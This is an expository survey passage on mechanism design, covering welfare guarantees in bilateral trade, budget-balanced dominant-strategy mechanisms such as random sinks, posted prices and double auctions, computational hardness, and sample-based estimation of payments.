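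Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, prove that any share guaranteed for a single buyer and seller also holds in matching markets, so competition between possible partners does not make the worst case worse. They also find better guarantees for restricted priors, such as those with a monotone hazard rate. This means that among buyers who value the object at $v$ or more, the density of those at exactly $v$ does not fall as $v$ rises. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, but the long-tailed distributions under which half is lost do not. If buyers' priors satisfy it, the guaranteed share is about 0.725 whatever the sellers' priors. Earlier results had placed it between 0.582 and 0.736.

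| Priors | Guaranteed share of the first best |
|---|---|
| Any independent types | 1/2 |
| Buyers with a monotone hazard rate, any sellers | 0.725 |
| Two types per buyer, any finite number per seller | 4/5 |
| Two types per buyer and two per seller | 8/9 |

An example with two types on each side comes close to the last bound. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0.01, and the seller's cost is 0 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0.99. The best mechanism lets each trade that gains only 0.01 happen with probability $\tfrac23$, and it achieves $\tfrac{33}{37}$ of the first-best gains from trade, about 89.2%.

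The same paper contains a short argument about random offers. At $\lambda=1$, the objective with the multiplier splits into

$$E\bigl[(\psi_B(v)-c)\,x\bigr]+E\bigl[(v-\psi_S(c))\,x\bigr].$$

The two terms of the dual bound at $\lambda=1$ are at most the expected profits of the seller and the buyer, respectively, from naming the price. The gains from trade are at least the profit of whoever names the price, because the other side never loses. Random offers therefore achieve at least half of the dual bound. That bound is at least $\rho(1)=2/\pi$ of the first best, so random offers achieve at least $1/\pi$ of the first best.

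### How extreme the worst cases are

A worst-case ratio is a lower bound over all priors, so it doesn't measure the average or typical loss. The priors that bring the ratio close to one half are very unusual. In the family above with $\lambda=9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, half of all buyers value the object at less than about 0.001, and half of all sellers have a cost above 0.999. Solving for the best mechanism shows that it still keeps about 83% of the first best. The share falls to 56% at $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ and 51% at $\varepsilon=10^{-20}$.

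A low ratio also need not mean a large loss. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first best averages about 0.00003, because buyers and sellers almost never have anything to gain from trade, and the second best falls short of that by less than 0.00001. In the uniform case, the second best achieves a slightly larger share of the first best, 84%, but the loss is 0.026, thousands of times as much. To estimate the loss in a particular market, a designer has to solve the program with that market's distribution of values and costs.

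The designer also has to get that distribution right. If the low cost is even slightly more likely than the designer thought, the lottery with probability $\tfrac{27}{34}$ gives a buyer with value 3 a reason to lie, as do the BIC prices for efficient trade.

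## Dominant strategies and exact balance without full efficiency

A designer who doubts the prior can require DSIC and payments that sum to zero at every report, and accept worse decisions. On rich type sets, the Green–Laffont impossibility means that some of these decisions must be inefficient. The efficiency loss depends on the kind of decision.

### Leaving one agent out

Suppose three friends are choosing a film. The mediator can ignore friend 1's preferences, pick the best film for the other two, charge them Clarke payments, and give the money to friend 1. Friend 1's report has no effect, and the others face an ordinary Clarke mechanism, so nobody gains by lying. The payments sum to zero. Nath and Sandholm call an agent in friend 1's position a sink.

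If friend 2 values film A at 3 and film B at 0, and friend 3 values A at 0 and B at 1, the mediator picks A and friend 2 pays 1 to friend 1. If friend 1 values A at 0 and B at 4, the group's total value from A is 3, which is 2 less than it would get from B.

Nath and Sandholm prove that a mechanism has a sink if it is DSIC, neutral, budget-balanced at every report and uses no lotteries, and if each agent may assign the alternatives any values in an open interval of width $M$. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the alternatives changes only their names.

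The proof starts from a result of Mishra and Sen, by which such a mechanism must choose the alternative $d$ that maximises a weighted sum $\sum_i w_iv_i(d)$, with fixed weights that are not negative. An agent with weight zero is a sink. If all weights are positive, the payments must be

$$\tau_i=h_i(v_{-i})-\frac1{w_i}\sum_{j\ne i}w_jv_j(d).$$

With two agents, fix agent 2's type and take two types of agent 1, one that leads to A and one that leads to B. Subtracting one budget equation from the other cancels $h_1$, which depends only on agent 2. This leaves $\frac{w_2}{w_1}\bigl(v_2(A)-v_2(B)\bigr)$ equal to an expression that depends only on agent 1's types. But agent 2's value for A can change slightly without affecting either decision, and then the equation fails. At least one weight must therefore be zero.

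The theorem requires at least three alternatives. Three people choosing between two films can take a majority vote without payments, which meets all the other premises and has no sink, since every report counts. The theorem also requires neutrality. Without it, a group could keep a default unless everyone agrees to one particular change at payments fixed in advance, and this rule has no sink either.

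The best deterministic mechanism covered by the theorem has one sink and weights the others equally. Its loss can come close to $M$ when the sink strongly prefers one alternative and the others slightly prefer another. Nath and Sandholm divide this loss by $nM$ and report an inefficiency of $1/n$. The loss per person approaches zero as the group grows, but the worst-case total loss stays at $M$.

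### What lotteries gain

With two alternatives, choosing the sink at random roughly halves the worst expected loss. The loss can be near $M$ only if the other agents are almost evenly balanced and the sink's vote would have changed the outcome. At most half of the agents (rounded up) can be in that position at once.

With more alternatives than agents, random sinks don't improve the worst case. Suppose three friends choose among films A, B, C and D, with values between −5 and 5. Each friend hates a different one of the first three films and values it at −4.9, values the other two at 4.9, and values D at 4.8. D is best, with a total of 14.4. But if the mediator makes the friend who hates A the sink and leaves out that friend's values, the other two choose A, which has a total of 4.9 across all three friends. The loss is 9.5 whoever the sink is, so no way of drawing the sink can reduce it.

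Mechanisms without a sink might do better, but nobody has a full description of the randomised ones. Nath and Sandholm therefore use a linear program that minimises a variable $\ell$, subject to the usual DSIC, lottery and balance constraints and the requirement that $\ell$ be at least the expected loss at every profile. They solve it for two agents and two alternatives, with values limited to a few levels. Limiting the values removes constraints, so the optimum is a lower bound on the smallest achievable worst-case loss in the original problem.

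With three levels, the program has 81 profiles and 325 variables. Nath and Sandholm give dual weights that prove the worst expected loss is at least $M/7$. With more levels, a solver raised the bound above $0.2M$. A random sink loses at most $0.5M$ in this case, so the best mechanism's worst expected loss is between $0.2M$ and $0.5M$.

Nath and Sandholm also tested random sinks on real ratings of films and jokes. The average loss was about a fifth of the worst case for groups of 10 and almost a hundredth for groups of 210. The evidence from films is weaker than it looks because most of the film preferences were probably simulated. The average user had rated only about 0.5% of the films, and they filled the gaps with random draws from each film's other ratings.

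### One object and many claimants

The four heirs who value a painting at 10, 8, 6 and 4 can also use a random sink. They leave out one heir at random, hold a Vickrey auction among the rest and give the revenue to the heir left out. The first heir gets the painting with probability $\tfrac34$ and the second with probability $\tfrac14$. No money leaves the family, so its total averages 9.5, compared with 9 under Bailey–Cavallo refunds. However, if the first heir's value were 20, the random sink would lose an average of 3 of the possible 20, while the refunds would still lose only 1.

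Mishra and Sharma generalise this procedure to ranking mechanisms. The bidder with the $k$th highest value gets the object with a fixed probability $\pi_k$, which never rises with $k$. Under DSIC, a bidder who overtakes a rival must pay the rival's value times the resulting increase in the probability of winning. The mediator then returns the revenue through refunds that do not depend on the recipient's own bid.

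To see when the refunds can return exactly the revenue, suppose that $m$ of the $n$ bidders have value 1 and the rest have value 0. The revenue is

$$R_m=\pi_1+\dots+\pi_m-m\pi_m.$$

If $f_j$ is the refund of a bidder who faces $j$ ones, balance requires $m f_{m-1}+(n-m)f_m=R_m$ for every $m$. In an ordinary auction, the alternating sum from the impossibility proof shows that no refunds satisfy these equations. Here the designer can change the probabilities until the alternating sum of the revenues is zero, which happens when

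$$\pi_1-\binom{n-1}{1}\pi_2+\binom{n-1}{2}\pi_3-\dots=0.$$

This single equation is enough for all bids because the problem reduces to ones and zeros, as it did for the best refunds. The random sink satisfies it with $\pi_1=1-1/n$ and $\pi_2=1/n$.

With 14 bidders, the coefficients for the top six ranks are 1, −13, 78, −286, 715 and −1,287. Because the sixth coefficient is so large, a tiny chance of winning at rank 6 can offset a probability close to 1 at rank 1. Ranks 2 to 5 must each have at least the same chance as rank 6, because the probabilities cannot increase from one rank to the next. If ranks 2 to 6 all have probability $p$, the equation becomes $\pi_1=793p$. Since $\pi_1+5p=1$, this gives $p=\tfrac1{798}$ and $\pi_1=\tfrac{793}{798}$, or 99.4%.

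On average over the lottery, the top bidder pays about 99% of the second-highest value minus about 8% of the third-highest, with smaller corrections for the next three. The other 13 bidders share this money. No bidder has an expected loss at any profile of values, so the mechanism is ex post IR before the draw.

Mishra and Sharma prove that no other ranking mechanism with DSIC and exact balance gives the top bidder a better chance of getting the object. Since the other bidders may value the object at zero, this chance is also the guaranteed share of the total value. The table compares it with the share that bidders keep in an efficient auction with the best refunds, where some money leaves the group.

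| Bidders | Random sink | Best ranking mechanism | Efficient auction, best refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 57.1% |
| 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| 14 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With four or five bidders, sometimes giving the object to the wrong person has a better worst case than using refunds that lose money. The refunds have the better worst case when there are six or more bidders. A more complex mechanism that doesn't depend only on rank might beat both balanced mechanisms, but Mishra and Sharma do not know of one.

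### A price set in advance

With one buyer and one seller, the requirements are DSIC, exact balance and ex post IR. In a mechanism without lotteries, no money can change hands if there is no trade, because whoever paid would lose. If there is trade, the price cannot depend on the buyer's report, since a buyer who could trade at two prices would always submit the report that gave the lower price. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, point out that the same is true of the seller. The buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so the price depends on neither report, and the mediator in such a mechanism can only post a price and let both sides accept or refuse.

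Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are "essentially the only mechanisms" of this kind, even when lotteries are allowed. According to Liu and colleagues, the proof covers rules that are deterministic, twice continuously differentiable or made up of blocks. Each such mechanism is equivalent to drawing a price from a distribution that does not depend on the reports.

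The equivalence is not always obvious. Suppose value and cost lie between 0 and 1, and the agents trade at the halfway price $(v+c)/2$ with probability $v-c$ whenever $v>c$. This price depends on the reports, but each agent gets the same expected gain from every report as when a mediator draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agents trade only if both accept it. Both accept with probability $v-c$, and the average accepted price is $(v+c)/2$. If the agents instead always traded at the halfway price when $v>c$, they would have an incentive to exaggerate. The lottery removes that incentive because exaggerating lowers the probability of trade.

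Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extend the result for deterministic mechanisms to bargaining over several goods.

#### Lotteries with finitely many types

With finitely many types, posted prices are not always the best choice. In the trade with buyer values 1 and 3 and seller costs 0 and 2, suppose the agents always trade at $(3,0)$, for a price of 1.5, and trade with probability $\tfrac34$ at $(1,0)$ and $(3,2)$, for prices of 1 and 2 respectively. A buyer with value 3 who knows that the cost is 0 gains 1.5 by reporting truthfully and $\tfrac34(3-1)=1.5$ by claiming a value of 1. A seller with cost 0 who knows that the value is 3 also gains 1.5 either way. The mechanism is DSIC, the budget balances, and nobody trades at a loss.

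If all types are equally likely, the average gain is 1.125, which is 90% of the first best. The best posted price achieves 1, or 80%, because it misses one of the two marginal trades entirely. No DSIC and ex post IR mechanism can exceed 1.125 without running a deficit. If the marginal trades have probabilities $a$ and $g$, then at $(3,0)$ the buyer can secure $2a$ and the seller $2g$ by lying. Their total cannot exceed the available gain of 3, so $a+g$ is at most 1.5.

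*Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* finds that posted prices become the only DSIC and ex post IR mechanisms once the designer also requires what it calls allocation maximality.

#### Letting the mediator keep money

For deterministic mechanisms, allowing the mediator a surplus doesn't help. Schwartz and Wen (2008), in *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*, observe that under DSIC each agent faces a price set by the other's report. Neither price falls as that report rises, so the buyer's price is lowest when the seller's cost is lowest, and the seller's price is highest when the buyer's value is highest. When the cost is lowest and the value is highest, the buyer's price must be at least the seller's to avoid a deficit. Posting that lowest buyer's price to both agents therefore allows every trade the original mechanism allowed, and perhaps more.

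With uniform values, the best posted price is $\tfrac12$, which yields an average gain of $\tfrac18$. Requiring dominant strategies therefore loses a ninth of the second-best gains of $\tfrac9{64}$. Lotteries change the conclusion about surpluses. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism that lets the mediator keep money and achieves larger expected gains than any posted price.

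### What a posted price guarantees

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best posted price achieves at least 0.738024 of first-best welfare whenever value and cost are independent. Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number. No larger share can be guaranteed for all priors, even by other mechanisms that are DSIC, ex post IR and exactly balanced.

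The proof fixes the buyer's prior and looks for a random price whose expected gains meet a target at every seller cost. Such a price exists if the required probabilities add up to at most 1. If the random price meets the target on average, some fixed price does too. To finish the proof, Lin and colleagues find the buyer prior that requires the largest total probability. They use a certificate much like a dual solution, which writes the gap between this worst case and any other buyer prior as a sum of integrals that cannot be negative.

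Near the worst case, almost all buyers have moderate values and a tiny fraction have very high ones, while sellers' costs are spread over the moderate range. A low price excludes many sellers, but a price high enough to attract them all excludes the buyers with moderate values.

#### Welfare and gains from trade

Welfare here is the value of the object to whoever ends up with it, so it includes what the object was worth to the seller at the start. If the average cost is $C$, the first-best gains are $G$, and a mechanism achieves a share $s$ of those gains, its share of welfare is

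$$\frac{C+sG}{C+G}.$$

In the uniform case, $C=\tfrac12$ and $G=\tfrac16$. Banning trade would achieve 75% of the maximum welfare, more than the guaranteed 73.8%, but none of the gains from trade. The best posted price achieves 75% of the gains and 93.75% of the maximum welfare.

No posted price guarantees any fixed share of the gains. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value exceeds $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and the chance that the seller's cost is at most $t$ is $e^{-\lambda(1-t)}$. The product of the two is $e^{-\lambda}$ at every $t$, so the first-best gains are also $e^{-\lambda}$. The best posted price is $\tfrac12$, and it achieves a share of

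$$\frac{2}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda/2}\right)$$

of them. This is about 20% for $\lambda=10$ and falls towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. BIC mechanisms, by contrast, always achieve at least half of the gains.

Lin and colleagues calculate the exact guarantee for each ratio of first-best gains to the seller's average cost.

| Gains relative to average cost | Guaranteed share of the gains |
|---|---|
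| about 2.6 | 64% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 26% |

The welfare guarantee is lowest at a ratio of about 2.6. At smaller ratios, the price may lose more of the gains, but the gains are a smaller part of welfare.

The mediator needs the priors to find the best price. If the priors are wrong, the price may be poor, but neither side gains a reason to lie. A mediator who knows just one side's prior can still guarantee 0.738 of welfare by drawing the price at random. Lin and colleagues credit this result to Cai and Wu.

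Giving up dominant strategies for one side improves the guarantee slightly. Dobzinski and Shaulker let the buyer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, subject to a minimum price chosen from the priors. The seller still has a dominant strategy, accepting any offer that covers the seller's cost, but the buyer has to use the prior over that cost to work out the best offer. With a suitable minimum price, this mechanism achieves at least 0.746 of first-best welfare.

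### Dropping a trade in larger markets

With many buyers and sellers, traders outside the efficient set can help set the price. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, uses them in a mechanism that needs no prior. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. The mediator sorts the buyers from the highest value down and the sellers from the lowest cost up, as in this market:

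| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Seller's cost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The first three pairs should trade, for a total gain of $11+8+5=24$. The mediator first tries a price of 9.5, halfway between the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost. If the third buyer and the third seller could both accept it, all three pairs would trade at that price and the budget would balance.

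Here the third buyer would refuse, so the mediator drops the third pair, charges the other two buyers 9 each and pays the other two sellers 4 each. The prices come from the dropped traders' reports, so the remaining traders cannot improve their terms by lying.

The two remaining trades create a gain of 19. Since the mechanism loses at most the least valuable of $k$ efficient trades, it always keeps at least $1-1/k$ of the gains. If there is only one efficient trade, this bound is zero.

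In the example, the mediator keeps 10 of the 19. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) point out in *SBBA* that the mediator can keep almost all of the gains, and they give a version that balances the budget exactly. In that version, all three pairs would trade at the fourth seller's cost if the third buyer's value were at least that high. It is lower, so the mediator drops only the third buyer and sets everyone's price at that buyer's value, 9. The two remaining buyers trade with two sellers chosen at random from the first three.

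The average gain is $22-\tfrac23(1+2+4)\approx17.3$. This is less than the 19 from McAfee's mechanism, but the traders keep all of it, whereas they keep only 9 under McAfee's. The lottery is necessary because all three sellers would like to sell at a price of 9. If the mediator always excluded the seller with the highest cost, that seller could understate the cost in order to trade. The expected gains are again at least $1-1/k$ of the first best.

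In *Strongly Budget Balanced Auctions for Multi-Sided Markets*, Gonen and Segal-Halevi reject a simpler way to balance McAfee's mechanism, which is to remove a random trader beforehand and give that trader the surplus, as with a sink. They object that this would attract "sellers" with nothing to sell and "buyers" with no money, who came only for a chance at the surplus. They extend the exactly balanced auction to trades that need more than two kinds of participant, such as a buyer, a seller and a transporter. When each trade needs one of each kind, they prove the same guarantee of $1-1/k$.

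Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2017) cover traders who want or own several units, provided each additional unit is worth no more to them than the one before. Their mechanism is also DSIC, ex post IR and exactly balanced without a prior, and its gains approach the first best as the market grows.

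## Solving the programs when there are many agents or types

McAfee's double auction only has to sort the reports, so extra traders barely slow it down. The linear programs instead set a decision or payment in advance for every report profile, and there are $K^n$ profiles when $n$ agents have $K$ types each. The table shows this growth for eight types per agent.

| | 2 agents | 8 agents | 128 agents |
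|---|---|---|---|
| Report profiles | 64 | 16,777,216 | $3.9\times10^{115}$ |
| DSIC constraints in the full program | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | $4.0\times10^{118}$ |
| Pivot terms, if payments are Groves payments | 16 | 16,777,216 | $6.3\times10^{116}$ |
| Participation and revenue constraints on the pivot terms | 17 | 65 | 1,025 |
| Constants in the closed-form solution | 2 | 8 | 128 |

A computer that handled a billion profiles per second would take a fiftieth of a second with eight agents and about $10^{99}$ years with 128. A faster solver would not help, because even writing down a decision for each profile takes too long.

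### When the mediator may not use lotteries

With only two agents, the full program is small, and a solver handles it easily if the mediator may choose decisions at random. Many organisations would not accept random decisions, and without them the problem can be hard even for two agents. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for BIC mechanisms without payments by building a mechanism-design problem whose solution also solves the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for a large class of other problems, and nobody has found such a method.

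Suppose the bag holds a weight of $C$ and the items weigh $W$ in total. Agent 1's type is one of the items, with probability proportional to the item's weight. Agent 2 is either keen or modest, with equal probability. A keen agent 2 values a decision $Z$ so highly that the mediator should always choose it when agent 2 reports being keen. When agent 2 reports being modest and agent 1 reports item $j$, the mediator can sensibly either "pack" the item, which benefits only agent 1, or choose a decision $Y$, which benefits only agent 2. The agents' values are set so that packing an item raises their average total in proportion to the item's value.

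A modest agent 2 values $Y$ at $W$, so it gets $W$ minus the packed weight on average if it reports truthfully. If it claims to be keen, the outcome is $Z$, which it values at $W-C$. Truthful reporting is therefore best only if the packed weight is at most $C$, and the best truthful mechanism packs the bag optimally.

For example, suppose the bag holds 5 and the items are a tent (weight 4, value 7), a stove (weight 3, value 5) and a lamp (weight 2, value 3). The best choice is the stove and the lamp, for a value of 8. With lotteries, the mediator can pack the tent for certain and the stove with probability one third, which exactly fills the bag on average and has an expected value of about 8.67. This version is easy to solve by taking the items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the bag is full.

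A computer can solve knapsack problems quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, so this proof leaves open whether only problems with very large numbers are hard. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for DSIC shows that problems without large numbers can be hard too. It uses the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, which involves no large numbers.

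Each of two agents reports a point. If they report the same point, the mediator chooses either a high decision, worth 2 to each agent, or a low one, worth 1 to each. If they report two linked points, the mediator has to favour one agent, and the other gets only 1. The other agent could instead copy the favoured agent's report and get 2 if that point has the high decision. A truthful mechanism therefore cannot give the high decision to both of two linked points. The best mechanism gives it to as many points as possible, so finding that mechanism solves the network problem.

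Conitzer notes that the best deterministic mechanism is easy to find if money can leave the group without lowering the objective, because Groves payments then provide it. Requiring exact balance rules out this solution, because the agents can then pay only each other. He asked whether a polynomial-time method can find the best deterministic mechanism that is DSIC, ex post IR and exactly balanced, even for two agents with equally likely types.

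For some markets the answer is yes. With one buyer, one seller and one object, such a mechanism is a posted price, so the designer can try every buyer value and seller cost as the price. Babaioff, Frey and Nisan (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Gains From Trade in Small Markets*, give a polynomial-time method for one seller and two buyers with independent types. Each buyer faces a price that depends on the other buyer's report, and the seller accepts or refuses it. The best mechanism sometimes sells to the buyer with the lower value. Suppose the seller's cost and the first buyer's value are uniform between 0 and 1, and the second buyer's value is uniform between 0 and $\tfrac12$. If the buyers' values turn out to be 0.4 and 0.3 and the cost is 0, the best mechanism sells to the second buyer.

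Conitzer had been offering the general question to other researchers since 2015. In 2026 he posted it again in *More on AI and math*, after the language model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made partial progress on it. The model mostly found cases where lotteries beat every deterministic mechanism, as they do in the trade with buyer values 1 and 3 and seller costs 0 and 2.

*Even more on AI and math* reports that Conitzer's colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave the main version of the question to the same model, which solved it on the first try in nearly an hour. O'Donnell had suggested that the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard, so the answer is most likely that no polynomial-time method exists unless every problem in NP has one. If so, a mixed integer solver could still handle small cases, but no solver could be fast on every large one.

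### Learning a mechanism for a trading network

If the mechanism uses efficient decisions and Groves payments, there is no need to search over decisions, and only the pivot terms remain to be chosen. Osogami and colleagues (2023) look for pivot terms for trading networks, in which firms buy from and sell to each other through bilateral contracts. They require interim individual rationality and that the mechanism not lose money on average.

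They tested the program on the smallest possible networks, with one seller, one buyer and one possible trade. The seller's production cost is either low or high, as is the buyer's cost of handling the good before reselling it at a price of 1. They generated 1,642 random networks in which, by their theorem, any efficient mechanism that is DSIC and ex post IR runs a deficit at some report. With the exact prior, the solver found suitable pivot terms for all of them, and the mediator's average revenue was essentially zero.

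This is less encouraging than it looks, because the feasibility test for Groves payments fails in every network of this class if the firms' types are independent. The shortfall is the probability that both costs are low, multiplied by the loss that trade would cause if both were high. The types must therefore have been correlated under all 1,642 priors. With two types per firm, any correlation is enough to pass the test, because the pivot terms can then serve as bets on the other firm's report.

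Osogami and colleagues observe that infeasible cases seem to have probability zero in their random draws, and that payments can become large near such cases. In the trade with buyer values 1 and 3 and seller costs 0 and 2, suppose each value and each cost has probability one half, and a buyer with value 3 gives cost 0 a probability of 0.51, while a buyer with value 1 gives it 0.49. If the two agents share the burden equally, each agent's pivot term has to vary by at least 13.75 with the other's report, although no trade gains more than 3. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, that minimum rises to 126.25.

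A mediator that doesn't know the prior can learn from past reports. It can run a Groves mechanism for a while, at a loss if necessary, and agents will report honestly because doing so is a dominant strategy. The mediator can then replace the expectations in the program with sample averages.

The participation constraints need more care because each concerns a single type, and a rare type may never appear in the sample. Osogami and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the average total value from an agent's type, and use the lower end of the prediction's confidence interval. They also raise the amount the mediator must collect by one standard deviation.

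With small samples, these precautions made some of the learning problems infeasible even though the true problems were feasible. With 512 or more samples, all the learning problems were feasible. The learned mechanisms usually satisfied participation and budget balance under the true prior, and did so more often with larger samples.

A firm's type also becomes long in larger networks, because it includes a value for every set of trades. With ten possible trades, that is 1,024 numbers per firm. To shorten this list, Osogami and colleagues start from two pivot terms. The first, Clarke's, never causes a deficit. The second is the best total that the remaining firms could reach through trades that do not involve firm $i$. It keeps participation voluntary at every profile as long as no firm's presence lowers the total. Each term depends on the other firms' values for just one set of trades, so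 the learned pivot term uses only those values. With the exact prior, this shorter list was still enough in all 1,642 networks. With samples, some learning problems that had been feasible became infeasible.

### Estimating the charges from samples

Once the mediator knows each agent's $\kappa_i$, the largest charge its weakest type can bear, the closed-form solution determines everyone's payment from a single efficient decision. But the exact value of $\kappa_i$ depends on the efficient total at all $K^n$ profiles.

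The mediator can estimate the expected efficient total for each type of agent $i$ by fixing that type, drawing the other agents' types from the prior, and averaging the efficient total over many draws. Sampling every type equally often would waste effort, since $\kappa_i$ depends only on the type whose average total minus its floor is lowest. Osogami and colleagues therefore treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which slot machines to play. Each type is an arm, and pulling it means drawing a profile that includes this type and computing the efficient total.

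Most bandit algorithms are designed to identify the best arm. The mediator needs only the best arm's mean, because it must know how much the weakest type can be charged, not which type is weakest. Either task can be much harder than the other. If one arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and all the others always pay 0, the best arm is easy to identify, but estimating its mean takes many pulls. If half of a large number of arms always pay 1 and the rest pay slightly less on average, one pull of each arm shows that the best mean is close to 1, but finding an arm that certainly has the best mean takes many more pulls.

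The experiments use an algorithm called successive elimination. With totals rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and floors of zero, it works as follows:

1. Draw one profile for each remaining type and update the averages.
2. After $t$ rounds, compute the margin of error $\alpha_t=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2t}\log\tfrac{\pi^2Kt^2}{3\delta}}$.
3. Drop every type whose average exceeds the lowest average by $2\alpha_t$ or more.
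4. Stop once $\alpha_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and return the lowest average.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given average is off by $\alpha_t$ or more after $t$ rounds is at most $6\delta/(\pi^2Kt^2)$. These bounds sum to $\delta$ over all $K$ types and all rounds, so the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. With eight types, $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the algorithm needs about 4,500 draws for each type that remains at the end.

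Osogami and colleagues prove that the best possible method needs on the order of $(K/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ draws for one agent. For all the charges together, the bound is of order

$$\frac{nK}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac n\delta .$$

The logarithm contains an extra $n$ because all $n$ estimates must be accurate at once. In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is a share of the range of possible totals, which grows with the number of agents. For a fixed error in money, the bound grows roughly as $n^3$, which is still tiny compared with $8^n$.

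#### Runs with up to 128 agents

The runs used the simulated market in which each agent can buy or sell one unit. Matching the highest values with the lowest costs gives the efficient decision, so each draw takes little computation. With four or eight types per agent, the number of distinct profiles the algorithm evaluated grew slightly more slowly than the number of agents. In an exact calculation with eight types, each added agent multiplies the number of evaluations by eight. The runs that varied the number of agents, up to 128, took a little over two hours in total on one processor core.

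Adding types reduced the advantage because each new type is another arm. Each draw would also take much longer in markets where finding even one efficient decision is hard.

Osogami and colleagues compared the resulting mechanisms with exact solutions only for eight agents, where exact solutions can still be computed. The agents' expected utilities were nearly the same under both, but the mediator's revenue differed noticeably. If the mediator charges each agent its estimated $\kappa_i$, each agent is affected only by the error in its own charge, while the mediator's revenue includes the sum of all eight errors.

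If the mediator aims for a balanced budget instead, it sets charges that add up to $n-1$ times the estimated average total. With eight agents, an error of 0.05 in that average changes revenue by 0.35, or only about 0.04 per agent.

The mediator can protect itself by aiming for slightly more revenue than it needs. In one run, a target of 0.1 instead of 0 raised revenue by 0.1 and cost each of the eight agents 0.0125.

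To ensure participation and meet the budget with high probability, the mediator has to build a margin into every charge and into the revenue target. If every estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, measured in money, such charges exist whenever the feasibility test holds with at least $(4n-2)\varepsilon$ to spare. The two sisters with equal shares of a house have 0.5 to spare, so the estimates can be off by about 0.08. With eight agents and the same amount to spare, they can be off by only about 0.017.

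### Types between the grid points

A designer often approximates a continuum of types with a finite list. Groves payments with efficient decisions remain truthful for types missing from the list, because the proof of truthfulness does not depend on the list. A program that chooses the decisions as well as the payments enforces truthfulness only for the listed types.

When types are single numbers, this does not undermine honesty. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, cite a proof by Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg that an agent with a missing type always has a dominant choice among the listed reports. Lundy and Fu add that honesty can also be preserved when the mediator can always give any agent less without changing what the others get. If one agent has a missing type, the mediator can let that agent choose from its usual options and give everyone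 else nothing. The others then have no reason to lie, although this may waste a great deal of value.

Outside these cases, a mechanism can be DSIC on the list and have no DSIC extension to the types in between. In Lundy and Fu's example, two agents receive bundles of three goods. A type lists the value of one unit of each good, and the possible types are

$$A=(1,0,0),\quad B=(0,1,0),\quad C=(0,0,1),\quad D=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13).$$

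The original mechanism charges nothing. Its bundles force all of agent 1's reports to have the same price in any truthful extension, for any fixed report by agent 2. When agent 1 has the type $(\tfrac49,\tfrac49,\tfrac19)$, the average of $A$, $B$ and $D$, it prefers the bundle with the most of the first two goods at equal prices. Lundy and Fu show that a DSIC extension must provide that bundle.

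If agent 2 reports $A$, agent 1 gets $(1,1,0)$, and the only feasible decision that allows this also gives agent 2 $(1,1,0)$. If agent 2 reports $D$, agent 1 gets $(4,4,0)$, and agent 2 gets either $(2,2,0)$ or $(4,4,0)$. If agent 2 gets $(2,2,0)$, type $A$ would gain 1 in value by claiming to be $D$, so reporting $D$ must cost at least 1 more than reporting $A$. But type $D$ gains only $\tfrac23$ in value by reporting honestly, so the extra cost can be at most $\tfrac23$. If agent 2 gets $(4,4,0)$, the extra cost would have to be at least 3 and at most 2, so no payments work in either case. A larger example shows that lotteries do not always help.

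Missing types can also reduce how much money a mediator can collect. Suppose the mediator must give an agent exactly one of 100 items. Most likely, the agent values every item at 1. Otherwise, it values a single item at 1 and the rest at 0, and the mediator gives it that item. The mediator can charge 1 in every case.

If we add a type that values every item at 0.01, voluntary participation limits that type's payment to 0.01. The type that values every item at 1 can then claim to be the added type, so it also pays at most 0.01. If the type with value 1 has probability 0.99, expected revenue falls from 1 to at most 0.02, even though the added type has probability zero. This cannot happen if the mediator may give the agent nothing, because the mediator can then exclude the added type.

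### Markets that no sample can describe

Sampling can fail when types are correlated, and a finer grid does not fix this. For one buyer and one seller, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to find a posted price whose average gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best posted price's, even if the types are correlated. For one seller and two buyers, Babaioff and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough for every correlated prior, even if the mechanism need only be BIC and interim IR and balance its budget on average.

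The proof compares two markets. In the first, the cost and the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and every mechanism loses some of the first-best gains. In the second, a very long list of such triples is drawn in advance, and one of them is picked at random each time. No number appears twice on the list, so one buyer's value reveals the other's value and the seller's cost. A mediator who knows the list can look up the losing buyer's report and set a price just below the winner's value. The winner cannot influence this price, and trade is efficient.

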